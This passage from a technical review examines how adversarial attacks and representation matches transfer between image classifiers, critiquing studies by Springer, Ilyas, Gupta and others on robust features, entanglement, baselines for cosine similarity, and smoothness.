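for some invertible matrix Q. The two changes cancel in the output:

w̃ · φ̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Both networks give the same output for every possible image, so any attack on the input transfers perfectly.

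Adding a change δ to the activations instead shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w̃ · δ = w · (Qδ), and these are not equal in general. Suppose the second network is a copy of the first with units 1 and 2 swapped, and only unit 1 of the original affects the output. Adding 1 to unit 1 changes the original's output but not the copy's, because the copy's unit 1 is the original's unit 2.

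To estimate how much of the effect usually survives, Gupta and colleagues take Q to be a random rotation or reflection. For a given length of δ, the attack that shifts the first network's output most points along w. The transfer ratio, which is the shift in the second network divided by the shift in the first, is then

T = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and a random direction. Its average is 0 and its variance is 1/H. Half the time the attack pushes the second network's output the wrong way. The average size of T, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(πH)), or 0.035 for a representation with 512 entries, so a typical attack keeps about 3.5% of its strength. Large values are very rare:

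Pr(|T| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

With 512 entries, the chance that even a fifth of the effect survives is less than 1 in 10,000.

None of this applies to a match made through the image. Suppose an attack alters an image x until its representation in the first network equals that of the target, φ(x) = φ(x_t). Multiplying both sides by Q⁻¹ gives

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x_t) = φ̃(x_t)

The match is also exact in the second network, because the earlier condition r_B(x) = g(r_A(x)) holds, with g being multiplication by Q⁻¹. A representation-targeted attack therefore transfers perfectly in Gupta and colleagues' setting, so their result is not an objection to using such an attack to test for feature overlap.

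An inexact match also carries over unchanged if Q is a rotation or reflection, because these preserve distances and angles. Other matrices can stretch some directions more than others, which can change how close the match is. In the budget example with w = 10, the attack closed 74% of A's squared gap. A network that reads the same two coordinates with equal weights is linearly related to A, but the same change closes only 38% of its gap.

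The match transfers because of the linear relation; having the same output is not enough. For example, the earlier networks, one reading coordinates 1 and 2 and the other reading coordinates 2 and 3, could both output coordinate 2. Their outputs would then agree on every input, so any attack on the output would transfer perfectly from one to the other. But for d = (2, 2, 2), matching the first network's whole representation would still close only half of the second network's squared gap.

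Gupta and colleagues also compared the two kinds of attack in real classifiers. They trained ten ResNet18 networks, which differed only in random seed, to about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then took 20 images of one class and looked for a single change that would make the networks assign all of them to another chosen class. In one version they added the change to the pixels, and in the other to the activations at one of four layers. They optimised the change on one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested it on networks they had not attacked.

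Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the new networks as on the source networks, or slightly worse. Changes to the activations worked much less well on the new networks, though some first-layer changes transferred somewhat, perhaps because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much at that layer. Attacking more networks at once did not seem to help, and allowing larger changes strengthened the attack on the source networks without improving transfer. Gupta and colleagues report a similar pattern in language models, where changes to internal activations transferred mainly between closely aligned models.

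The experiment supports the distinction between the two kinds of attack, but it tested only whether the networks output the chosen label, not whether a full match of the representation transfers. The allowed changes were also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest limit, 0.25, is about four times the 16/255 limit used in the ImageNet attacks.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than the random rotation the proof assumes. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), however, propose that networks trained on the same task extract highly correlated features, with only "trivial shifts and rotations" between them. In support, they report that training networks to have less correlated features can drastically reduce the transfer of attacks.

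A representation-targeted attack can test this idea. If two representations differ only by a shift and a rotation, a match made in one must be equally close in the other. If a close match fails to transfer, the relation does not hold for the altered image, even if it holds for every natural photo. For example, the outputs of the tail detectors with and without the faint pixel pattern are equal on every natural photo but differ once an attack introduces the pattern.

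## Images rebuilt from one classifier's features and shown to another

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer and colleagues looked for shared features in real classifiers. They replaced every photo in a test set with an image rebuilt from one classifier's features, then counted how many of these images a second classifier labelled correctly. They took a high score as a sign that the two classifiers use similar features.

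### Rebuilding the test images

The method comes from Ilyas and colleagues. To replace a test photo of a ship, the program starts the inversion loop from another photo chosen at random, say of a dog, and labels the finished image "ship".

The aim is an image that carries only what the source network uses. For a problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f should behave as follows on the rebuilt image x̂ of a photo x:

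E[y · f(x̂)] = E[y · f(x)] if f is one of the source network's features, and 0 otherwise

The rebuilt image x̂ keeps the source network's own features because each unit in that network's representation layer has nearly the same activation for x̂ as for x. The method starts from a random photo so that any other features left over from it do not predict the label on average. For example, one rebuilt ship starts from a photo of a dog and another from a photo of a frog.

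However, the loop may also change features that the source network doesn't use. While it adds a hull to match the source network's features, it might also add a waterline that only other networks respond to. Ilyas and colleagues assume this does not happen, but acknowledge that they cannot ensure it.

Ilyas and colleagues used the method to rebuild the CIFAR-10 training set from a network with ε = 0.5, then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. The new network labelled 85.4% of real test photos correctly, and 48.2% when an attacker could change each photo by up to 0.25 in ℓ2 norm. A network trained on the original photos labelled 4.5% correctly under the same attack. The researchers concluded that rebuilding had removed many of the non-robust features.

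### Scores on CIFAR-10

Springer and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set ten times, using ResNet-50 source networks with ε from 0 to 1. They then tested an ordinary ResNet-50, trained from different initial weights, and a robust one with ε = 0.5 on these images, where random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Real photos | 94.1% | 86.5% |
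| Rebuilt, ε = 0 | 58.3% | 9.93% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/256 | 77.3% | 9.97% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/32 | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/16 | 79.9% | 18.2% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/4 | 75.1% | 70.5% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/2 | 69.2% | 86.5% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1 | 56.3% | 70.0% |

The ordinary network did much worse on images from another ordinary network than on images from a slightly robust one. Its score rose by 19 points at just ε = 1/256 and peaked at ε = 1/32. Springer and colleagues found the same pattern with other initial weights, and concluded that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. They suggest that the score falls again at higher ε because very robust networks don't use some useful patterns, which are then missing from the rebuilt images. Very robust networks also make more errors. If the source network misclassifies a cat as a dog, the rebuilt image matches a "dog" representation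 but is still labeled "cat".

The robust network probably scored 9.93% because it labelled the rebuilt images by their starting photos. As in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, images rebuilt from an ordinary network still look much like those photos, so a robust network would probably label the altered dog photo "dog". The starting photos belong to random classes, so about one in ten of those labels would be correct. The score therefore shows that the robust network ignores the small changes, as it was trained to do, not that it shares nothing with the ordinary source network. Both networks could still respond to the shape of a ship, which the loop never had to create.

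Traces of the starting photo may also lower the ordinary network's score at ε = 0, because signs of a dog compete with signs of a ship. A more robust source network makes the loop change the photo more, which could raise the score even if the networks have no more features in common. The robust network's scores are a partial check on this. At ε = 1/32, the robust network still scored close to chance, so the starting photos had probably not disappeared, but the ordinary network's score was at its peak.

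A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating the two explanations because it used the same budget for every attack, an ℓ2 length of 2. Springer and colleagues made class-targeted attacks on ResNet-50 networks with different ε and tested them on ordinary networks of several designs. Attacks on an ordinary source network rarely produced the chosen label in the other networks, while attacks on a source network with ε near 1/16 did so far more often. The advantage of slight robustness therefore does not come only from a larger allowed change. This experiment measured only labels, but Springer and colleagues compared whole representations in their later ImageNet test.

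Slight robustness may help by removing quirks of the source network rather than by making its features more universal. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made attacks that had to fool one ResNet18 while ten others still classified the image correctly. These attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard attacks fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. An ordinary network evidently responds to many patterns that similar networks ignore, and the inversion loop can use those patterns too.

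Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that such quirks matter most in very small attacks. They measured each attack's effect on four networks that differed from the attacked one only in random seed, and compared it with the effect of swapping in a real photo of the target class. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 1/255, 64% of successful attacks had less than a tenth of the photo's effect. With a limit of 8/255, the share was 0.2%.

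They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that makes a network's loss less sensitive to small changes in its weights. At 1/255 it cut the share to 28%, but the features were as easy to change as in an ordinary network. Images rebuilt from a network trained this way would help show whether removing quirks is enough to produce the peak.

### Correct labels and matching representations

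Springer and colleagues write that if a second classifier scores highly on the rebuilt images, it must be using the same features as the source network, or very similar ones. This is too strong, because a classifier can label an image correctly without its representation matching closely. If a real ship activates 100 units in the second classifier, a rebuilt ship might get the right label by activating only 20 of them. In another classifier, it might activate 90 of the 100 and still be narrowly misclassified as a plane.

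The peak score of 83.7% therefore shows that the rebuilt images contain a lot of class information that the ordinary network can use. It doesn't mean the networks share 83.7% of their features, or that the destination network's representation of a rebuilt ship is close to its representation of the original photo. CIFAR-10 is an especially weak test of either, because a network can separate ten very different classes without much detail.

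### Three types of feature

The main question in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* is what non-robust features respond to. Springer and colleagues distinguish three types of feature:

- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns that people recognise, such as the shape of a dog.
- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small, predictive parts of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose.
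- Type C features are non-robust and respond to artefacts of the dataset, such as a faint noise pattern that happens to be more common in dog photos.

Their entanglement hypothesis is that many non-robust features in ordinary networks are of type B. An attack could then change the texture that a network associates with a dog's nose. The change would look like noise to a person, even though the network uses the same texture to recognise real dogs.

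The experiment tested the hypothesis by training classifiers to rely only on non-robust features and showing them images rebuilt from robust networks. These images were supposed to contain only robust features, so a rebuilt dog should have a nose but no dataset artefacts. Type B features would respond to such an image and type C features would not, so a score above chance would be evidence of type B.

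### Zero-robust and negative-robust classifiers

The zero-robust classifier learns from relabelled images like those Ilyas and colleagues used. Springer and colleagues made ten copies of each CIFAR-10 training image, one for each class. They added a small change to each copy, with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, that steered an ordinary network toward the copy's class, and they labelled the copy with that class. A photo of a dog therefore appears under all ten labels, so the classifier can predict the label from the small changes but not from the dog's visible shape.

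The small changes can contain traces of robust features, a problem called robust feature leakage. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can shift by 0.1. With random labels, the images labelled "cat" are cats with a value of 1.1 and dogs with a value of −0.9, which average 0.1. The images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A new network can learn the feature from this small difference, and the feature will then help it greatly on real photos.

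Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated the size of the effect with a linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on randomly relabelled images, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photos.

The negative-robust classifier controls for leakage. Its training labels shift every class to the next one, so all altered dogs are labelled "frog". In the cat-and-dog example, all cats would be labelled "dog" with a value of 0.9, and all dogs would be labelled "cat" with a value of −0.9. The robust feature now predicts the wrong class, and a small attack cannot reverse it. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.81%, below chance, after training on such labels. If a negative-robust classifier scores above chance, leaked robust features are therefore an unlikely explanation.

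| CIFAR-10 test images | Zero-robust | Negative-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Real photos | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 0 | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/256 | 35.1% | 15.8% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/64 | 27.2% | 16.6% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% |

Images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features (ε = 0) contain non-robust features by design, so the scores on them are not evidence of entanglement. On images from the more robust networks, the zero-robust classifier scored between 21% and 24%. Goh's classifier scored about the same through leakage alone, though on real photos.

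The case for entanglement therefore depends mainly on the negative-robust classifier, and its CIFAR-10 scores are weak evidence. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points, so the choice of images alone probably doesn't explain a score of 11.1%. But a network could score a point above chance for other reasons, such as associating blue images with ships. The robust network also scored 11.1% on one rebuilt set, when it was probably responding mostly to the starting photos. Training several negative-robust classifiers from different initial weights would better show how much such scores vary.

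The low scores do not count strongly against entanglement either. Springer and colleagues treat them as a lower bound, because the classifier has also learned misleading associations. Ilyas and colleagues measured these associations in a similar network, which gave 43.7% of real photos their correct label and 16.2% the label that the shifting rule would assign. A score near 10% could therefore hide a larger contribution from type B features. The classifier in this experiment was also weak, with 21.9% accuracy on real photos, compared with the 33.4% that Crawford and colleagues reached with the same kind of training.

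### ImageNet-9

Springer and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet-9, a low-resolution version of the nine-class Restricted ImageNet. On images rebuilt from networks with ε above 0, the zero-robust classifier scored 24% to 31% and the negative-robust one 18% to 24%. The researchers compare these scores with a chance level of 11.1%.

That level is correct only if the classes are equally common or the classifier predicts each class equally often. The "dog" class combines 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in the set, so about 58% of the photos show dogs if the original proportions were kept. A classifier that labeled 40% of the photos "dog" at random and divided the rest equally among the other classes would then score 26%.

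Another result suggests that the classes were unequal. A robust network scored 41.9% on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features, compared with 9.93% in the similar CIFAR-10 test. If 58% of the photos were dogs, two randomly chosen photos would belong to the same class about 37% of the time, so a network that recognised only the starting photo would score close to 37%.

The zero-robust scores on ImageNet-9 are therefore hard to interpret. The negative-robust scores are more convincing, because the shifted labels make "cat" the most common training label and few test photos show cats. A classifier that guessed at random, choosing each label as often as it appeared in training, would score about 9%. The negative-robust scores of 18% to 24% are well above chance, unless the rebuilt images made the classifier answer "dog" much more often than its training would suggest.

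### What else the rebuilt images contain

The entanglement test also assumes that images rebuilt from a robust network contain no separate non-robust features. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) gives a reason to doubt this. It reports results for four network designs trained on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from a robust ResNet-50. A small convolutional network scored 52.9% under a standard gradient attack that could change each pixel value by 8/255, but 0% under AutoAttack, a set of four stronger attacks. None of the other three scored above 0.4% under AutoAttack. If the networks had learned only robust features from these images, their scores under AutoAttack should not have been so close to zero.

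Crawford and colleagues found that most successful 8/255 attacks on a network trained on rebuilt images also affected its sister networks, which suggests that the attacks used patterns in the data rather than quirks of one network. They conclude that rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, citing Springer and colleagues in support. If a robust dog feature is built from many non-robust features, any image that contains the dog feature must also contain those non-robust features.

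Entanglement predicts this result, but it could also arise if the inversion loop added unrelated non-robust patterns as a side effect. In that case type C features could also raise the zero-robust and negative-robust scores. This seems less likely, because a robust source network responds only weakly to such patterns, so adding them would do little to match its features, but the test scores alone cannot rule it out.

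A separate problem is that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature can include a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows this. Suppose f = 0.6r + 0.8n, where r is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and n is unrelated to the label. The correlation of f with the label is 0.6. If an attack can shift n by 2, it can shift f by 1.6, which is enough to reverse that correlation. This feature would respond to a rebuilt dog and so look like type B, although it does not detect any small part of a dog.

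Ilyas and colleagues reply that training with shifted labels rules out such mixtures. With a mixture, the attack would change only n, so r would still indicate the original class and the new network would learn to give the wrong answer. The negative-robust classifier therefore controls for this problem as well as for leakage.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence against a strong form of the entanglement hypothesis. If non-robust features detect parts of real objects, networks trained in other ways should be able to learn from them too. Li and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 images from an ordinary classifier's features and trained networks on them by four methods, three of which use no labels. They then divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained by the same method on real photos. In the worst case the ratio was 0.31, compared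 with 0.79 for images rebuilt from a robust classifier. They conclude that non-robust features are mostly shortcuts that suit training with labels. But training without labels rewards a network less for learning a faint texture, even if the texture is part of a dog, so the low ratio does not rule out type B features.

Superposition could also explain why attacks look like noise. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), an attack changes many features whose only connection to its target is that the network represents them in overlapping directions. An attack toward "dog" might then contain no part of a dog. This plausibly explains some of the change, but it does not easily explain why relabelled images are useful for training. A network that learned to associate unrelated features with the label "dog" should do badly on real dogs, yet even the negative-robust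 classifier labels real photos correctly about twice as often as chance.

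## One family of source networks tested on twelve others

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer and colleagues directly measured how closely a second network's representation of a rebuilt image matches its representation of the original photo, which a correct label doesn't show. They made representation-targeted attacks on a family of ResNet-50s and ran the altered photos through twelve other networks.

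### Sources, images and optimiser

The ten source networks were ResNet-50s that another group had trained on ImageNet and released. They differed in the robustness parameter ε, which was 0 for one and ranged from 0.01 to 5 for the other nine. Springer and colleagues picked 1,000 photos at random, no two from the same class, and used ten as targets and the other 990 as starting images. For each source network, they altered every starting image once for each target, producing 9,900 altered images. Each attack minimised the ℓ2 distance between the source's representations of the altered image and of its target.

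The budget is 16/255 for all ten sources. This removes one doubt about the rebuilt test sets, where the program changed the photo much more when the source was robust than when it was ordinary.

The optimiser starts from the unaltered photo and repeats five steps:

1. Resize the current image by a random factor between 3/4 and 4/3, crop or pad it to 224 by 224 pixels, and sometimes flip it left to right.
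2. Compute the gradient of the distance to the target's representation with respect to every pixel value.
3. Divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries and add it to 0.9 times the running total from earlier rounds.
4. Move every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction the running total indicates will reduce the distance.
5. Clip any value that has moved more than 16/255 from where it started or has left the valid range.

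For class-targeted attacks, Springer and colleagues ran 300 rounds and blurred the gradient with a small Gaussian filter after step 2. They didn't blur it for representation-targeted attacks because blurring made those attacks transfer less well.

Unlike the linear examples, this attack does not look for the smallest match. Random resizing weakens changes that work only at one exact position or scale, so the optimiser screens out some quirks of the source network. The running total similarly carries the search past directions that help only briefly. The scores therefore show how much transfers when the attack is designed to transfer, and an attack without these steps would probably score lower for every source.

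Eight of the twelve destination networks are convolutional: Xception, VGG16, ResNet50V2, InceptionV3, MobileNetV2, DenseNet121, NASNetLarge and EfficientNetB4. Three are transformers: ViT, LeViT and CCT. The last is CLIP, a transformer that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions rather than to predict ImageNet classes. None of the twelve had adversarial training. The score for each source and destination is the cosine similarity between the destination's representations of the altered image and of its target, averaged over all 9,900 pairs.

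### Results on ImageNet

| Destination | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.543 | 0.404 |
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.577 | 0.673 | 0.636 | 0.539 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.431 | 0.517 | 0.504 | 0.425 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| NASNetLarge | 0.356 | 0.541 | 0.437 | 0.271 |
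| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| LeViT | 0.051 | 0.165 | 0.176 | 0.070 |
| CCT | 0.048 | 0.202 | 0.241 | 0.093 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

In every row, the score rises when the source network is slightly robust and falls at higher robustness. Across all ten sources, seven of the convolutional networks score highest at ε = 0.1, and ResNet50V2 scores highest at 0.5. The transformers, including CLIP, peak between 0.25 and 1. At ε = 5, most of the convolutional networks score no higher than with the ordinary source, but ResNet50V2 and all four transformers still do.

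Springer and colleagues also plotted the representations with t-SNE, a method that draws long vectors as points on a plane, keeping near neighbours together where possible. Altered images made with slightly robust sources form tight clusters by target. Images made with the ordinary source show little such grouping in most destination networks.

A separate test used the same source networks to make class-targeted attacks on 1,000 photos, one per class, each with a different wrong class as its target. The attacks used the logit loss, an objective that raises the target class's score before the network converts scores to probabilities. The table shows how often some of the destination networks output the target class.

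| Destination | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNetB4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Label transfer peaks at about the same values of ε as the cosines, which are smaller for convolutional networks and larger for transformers. Springer and colleagues take this to explain label transfer. In their account, an attack on a slightly robust source changes many features that the destination also uses, so it doesn't depend on a few vulnerable ones.

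They conclude that ordinary networks, even convolutional ones with similar designs, need not share many features with each other, but that a slightly robust network shares many features with every ordinary network they tested. They also conclude that very robust networks ignore some of the fragile features that ordinary networks rely on, so attacks built on them transfer less well than attacks built on slightly robust networks. *Uncovering Universal Features* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), a workshop version of the work, suggests that the features of a single slightly robust network may reveal something about every ordinary network trained on the same distribution. If so, interpretability researchers could save a great deal of effort.

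### The missing baseline

The cosines are evidently not comparable across destination networks, so CLIP's 0.529 does not necessarily indicate a better match than EfficientNetB4's 0.085. When the attacks aimed at a label and used the same ordinary source, EfficientNetB4 output the chosen class 39.6% of the time and CLIP only 0.4%.

The likely reason is that networks differ in how similar their representations of any two photos are. Springer and colleagues give no cosine for pairs of unaltered photos, though for the class-targeted attacks they plot how often each network gives an unaltered photo the target label. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Liang, Zhang and colleagues compared all pairs among 5,000 photos from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. The average cosine was 0.56 in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, 0.47 in CLIP's image encoder, and 0.99 in a ResNet with random weights.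 *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports a lower MSCOCO average for CLIP, around 0.3, so no single figure can serve as the baseline for all CLIP experiments.

The choice of baseline matters a good deal. If unaltered pairs average 0.47 in CLIP, the ordinary source covers 11% of the distance from that baseline to a perfect match, and the best source, at ε = 1, covers 27%. If they average 0.3, the figures are 33% and 45%. The ordinary source therefore seems to have little effect on CLIP under the first baseline but a substantial effect under the second.

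Comparisons along a row are safer because the photos and the destination network, and therefore the baseline, are the same for every source. The baseline therefore can't cause a peak within a row. The lowest score in a row is also a rough upper limit on the baseline, provided that no attack moves the altered image's representation away from the target on average. For EfficientNetB4 that limit is 0.074, so most of its score of 0.237 at ε = 0.1 must come from the attack.

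Even a real rise in similarity may not mean that the altered image has gained anything from its target. Suppose a network represents each photo as the sum of a part m, common to all photos, and a part specific to that photo. Suppose also that the specific parts all have the same length and that all the parts are at right angles to one another. If pairs of unaltered photos have a cosine of b, and the attack removes an image's specific part and leaves only m, that image will have a cosine of √b with every target. A baseline of 0.25 would then rise to 0.5 even though the image had gained nothing from the target. If each network's baseline were as high as its lowest score, this erasure could account for the highest score in ten of the twelve networks, all except NASNetLarge and CCT.

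The other results count against erasure as the full explanation. Erasure would move all altered images toward the same point, but the t-SNE plots show separate clusters for separate targets. Erasure also could not make ViT output one particular class out of a thousand in a third of cases. Part of the rise could still come from lost content. A simple control could measure how much by comparing each altered image with both its own target and the nine others, and counting only the difference as transfer.

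### The repeat on CIFAR-10

Springer and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with eight sources, from ε = 0 to ε = 1, and ten destination networks.

| Destination | ε = 0 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.655 | 0.494 |
| VGG16 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.638 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.483 | 0.545 | 0.536 | 0.353 |
| ViT | 0.269 | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.134 |
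| CLIP | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.772 | 0.755 |

All ten destinations peak at ε = 0.03 or 0.05, much lower than on ImageNet, mostly because CIFAR-10 images are smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a 224 by 224 photo has 49 times as many, so a change of a given ℓ2 length is seven times larger per value on CIFAR-10. An ε of 0.03 to 0.05 there is therefore equivalent to about 0.2 to 0.35 on ImageNet, which is inside the range where the ImageNet scores are highest. The peak is also close to the one in the rebuilt test sets.

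CLIP's scores stay between 0.755 and 0.773 whatever the source, probably because CLIP represents all such small, blurry pictures in much the same way. The scores are therefore nearly useless here, although their absolute values would make CLIP look like the network most affected by these attacks.

Slight robustness helps less on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, and the ordinary source does better. Xception's score is 0.609 with the ordinary source and 0.494 with the ε = 1 source. If the baseline is at most 0.494, at least 0.115 of the ordinary source's score is due to the attack. Ordinary networks therefore seem to have more in common on this dataset than Springer and colleagues' conclusion from ImageNet suggests.

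### How little do ordinary networks share?

The claim that ordinary networks overlap little depends on a single ordinary source network, the ResNet-50 with ε = 0. The twelve destination networks are also ordinary, but Springer and colleagues used none of them as a source, so they did not test, for example, VGG16 as a source with DenseNet121 as the destination. A different ordinary source might have shown more overlap.

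A low score from one source is also ambiguous, because an attack with a tight budget can fail to transfer even between networks that share features, as in the linear examples.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, provide some of the missing comparisons. They made untargeted attacks, which only try to cause an error, on eight source networks and measured the accuracy that remained in sixteen larger ones. Attacks made on an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet201 from 74.8% to 8.5%, while those made on an adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%. Results were similar for two sizes of EfficientNet and two sizes of vision transformer. Closely related networks can evidently share many of the patterns that an attack on an ordinary network exploits. The results for these pairs don't fit the view that ordinary networks have mostly private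 features, though the attacks tested only labels.

### The fall at high robustness

Springer and colleagues attribute the fall at high ε to features that very robust networks ignore. Poor matches in the source networks could also explain it. Highly robust networks are harder to match, as Engstrom and colleagues found when tight limits gave poor matches at ε = 3. The published cosines are all for destination networks, so it is unclear how close the altered images came to their targets in the source networks. If the match at ε = 5 was poor, little could transfer, however much the two networks have in common.

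One of Springer and colleagues' results makes this less likely to be the full explanation. They ran the class-targeted attacks on destination networks that were also adversarially trained, with ε = 3. Attacks made with ordinary sources did not transfer to these networks, and success rose substantially with the robustness of the source. Very robust sources therefore still produce effective attacks, but mainly against networks with similar training, as one would expect if very robust and ordinary networks use partly different features. However, a class-targeted attack can succeed even when the match is far from complete, so this result doesn't show how good the matches were. The missing source scores would show this, and they should be easy to compute.

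### Smoother gradients as an alternative explanation

Slight robustness might also help by making the source network easier to attack in a general way. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall in terms of two quantities, neither of which is a count of shared features.

One is smoothness, measured by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of a network's loss with respect to the pixel values. σ is how quickly the gradient changes in the direction where it changes fastest, so a small σ means a smooth network. The other is gradient similarity, the cosine between the source's and the destination's loss gradients for the same photo.

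Smoothness could matter because it limits how quickly the gradient changes as the attack alters the photo. Suppose the gradient has length 1. If σ = 10, moving 0.1 in the fastest-changing direction can change the gradient by as much as its original length. If σ = 0.5, that takes a distance of 2. In the first network, the attack soon follows bends in the loss that are peculiar to that network. In the second, the original direction remains useful for longer, so more of the change to the photo will affect a destination network that has a similar gradient at the starting photo.

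Adversarial training lowers σ as a side effect. At a photo where the loss has a local minimum, the gradient is zero, and the worst change of length ε raises the loss by about ½σε². Training on the worst nearby images penalises this increase and so penalises σ.

Zhang and colleagues measured both quantities in networks with different ε. As ε increased, smoothness improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to ordinary networks declined gradually throughout. In their account, transfer rises while smoothness is improving quickly and falls once it levels off.

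If this is right, other ways of smoothing a network should also improve transfer. They tried several that use no adversarial images. Input-gradient regularisation penalises large loss gradients with respect to the pixels, and Jacobian regularisation penalises class scores that change quickly with the pixels. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which Crawford and colleagues used to reduce quirks. The table gives the success of class-targeted attacks with a budget of 8/255. The sources are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

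| Training of the source | CIFAR-10, to VGG16 | CIFAR-10, to DenseNet121 | ImageNette, to VGG16 | ImageNette, to MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.7% | 68.8% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| Adversarial | 52.4% | 72.6% | 22.5% | 26.2% |
| Input-gradient | 62.8% | 75.2% | 33.6% | 34.1% |
| Jacobian | 69.6% | 90.0% | 41.4% | 36.5% |
| Sharpness-aware | 65.7% | 94.0% | 28.1% | 12.6% |
| Sharpness-aware and Jacobian | 77.6% | 97.6% | 50.0% | 41.4% |

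Adversarial training is not necessary for good label transfer, and at this budget other methods often work better. Its advantage is greater at 16/255, the budget in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. There, attacks from adversarially trained sources succeeded against MobileNetV2 on ImageNette 88.3% of the time, compared with 79.5% for Jacobian regularisation and 52.4% for sharpness-aware minimisation.

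The gradient similarities help to separate the two factors. Similarity averaged 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training of the source with a small ε improved transfer but barely changed the similarity, which was 0.139. Jacobian regularisation raised it to 0.185 and sharpness-aware minimisation to 0.196. So adversarial training with a small ε seems to improve transfer mainly by making the source smoother, while the other two methods also bring its gradients closer to the destination's.

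An attack from a smooth network still fails if the destination network responds to different patterns. Label smoothing, which trains a network on less confident labels, also lowered σ, but gradient similarity to the ordinary VGG16 dropped to 0.047. Even mild smoothing cut the success rate of targeted attacks on DenseNet121 at 8/255 from 68.8% to 15.6%.

On CIFAR-10, attack success correlated more strongly with smoothness at the larger budget (0.70 to 0.77 at 16/255, against 0.42 to 0.61 at 4/255) and less strongly with gradient similarity. A larger budget takes the attack further from the photo, where the initial gradient is a poorer guide. Smoothness may therefore matter a lot in the matching experiment, which uses the larger budget. On ImageNette, though, gradient similarity was the better predictor at every budget.

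These results do not rule out a change in feature overlap when a network becomes slightly robust. Zhang and colleagues measured label transfer and the gradient of a single number, the loss, not the match between whole representations. Two networks could come to share many more features without much change in that gradient. The two explanations may also partly describe the same process. In the linear example, lowering the weight on the fragile coordinate from 10 to 0.5 improves transfer and cuts the largest curvature of the matching loss by a factor of 100.

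Stopping a source network's training early also improves transfer. Earlier researchers had proposed that this happens because networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) tested this proposal by training ResNet-50s on two CIFAR-10 datasets from Ilyas and colleagues, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly non-robust features. Attacks from both networks transferred best at intermediate stages of training and then got worse, whereas the proposal predicts that longer training would improve attacks from the network trained on non-robust features and weaken those from the other.

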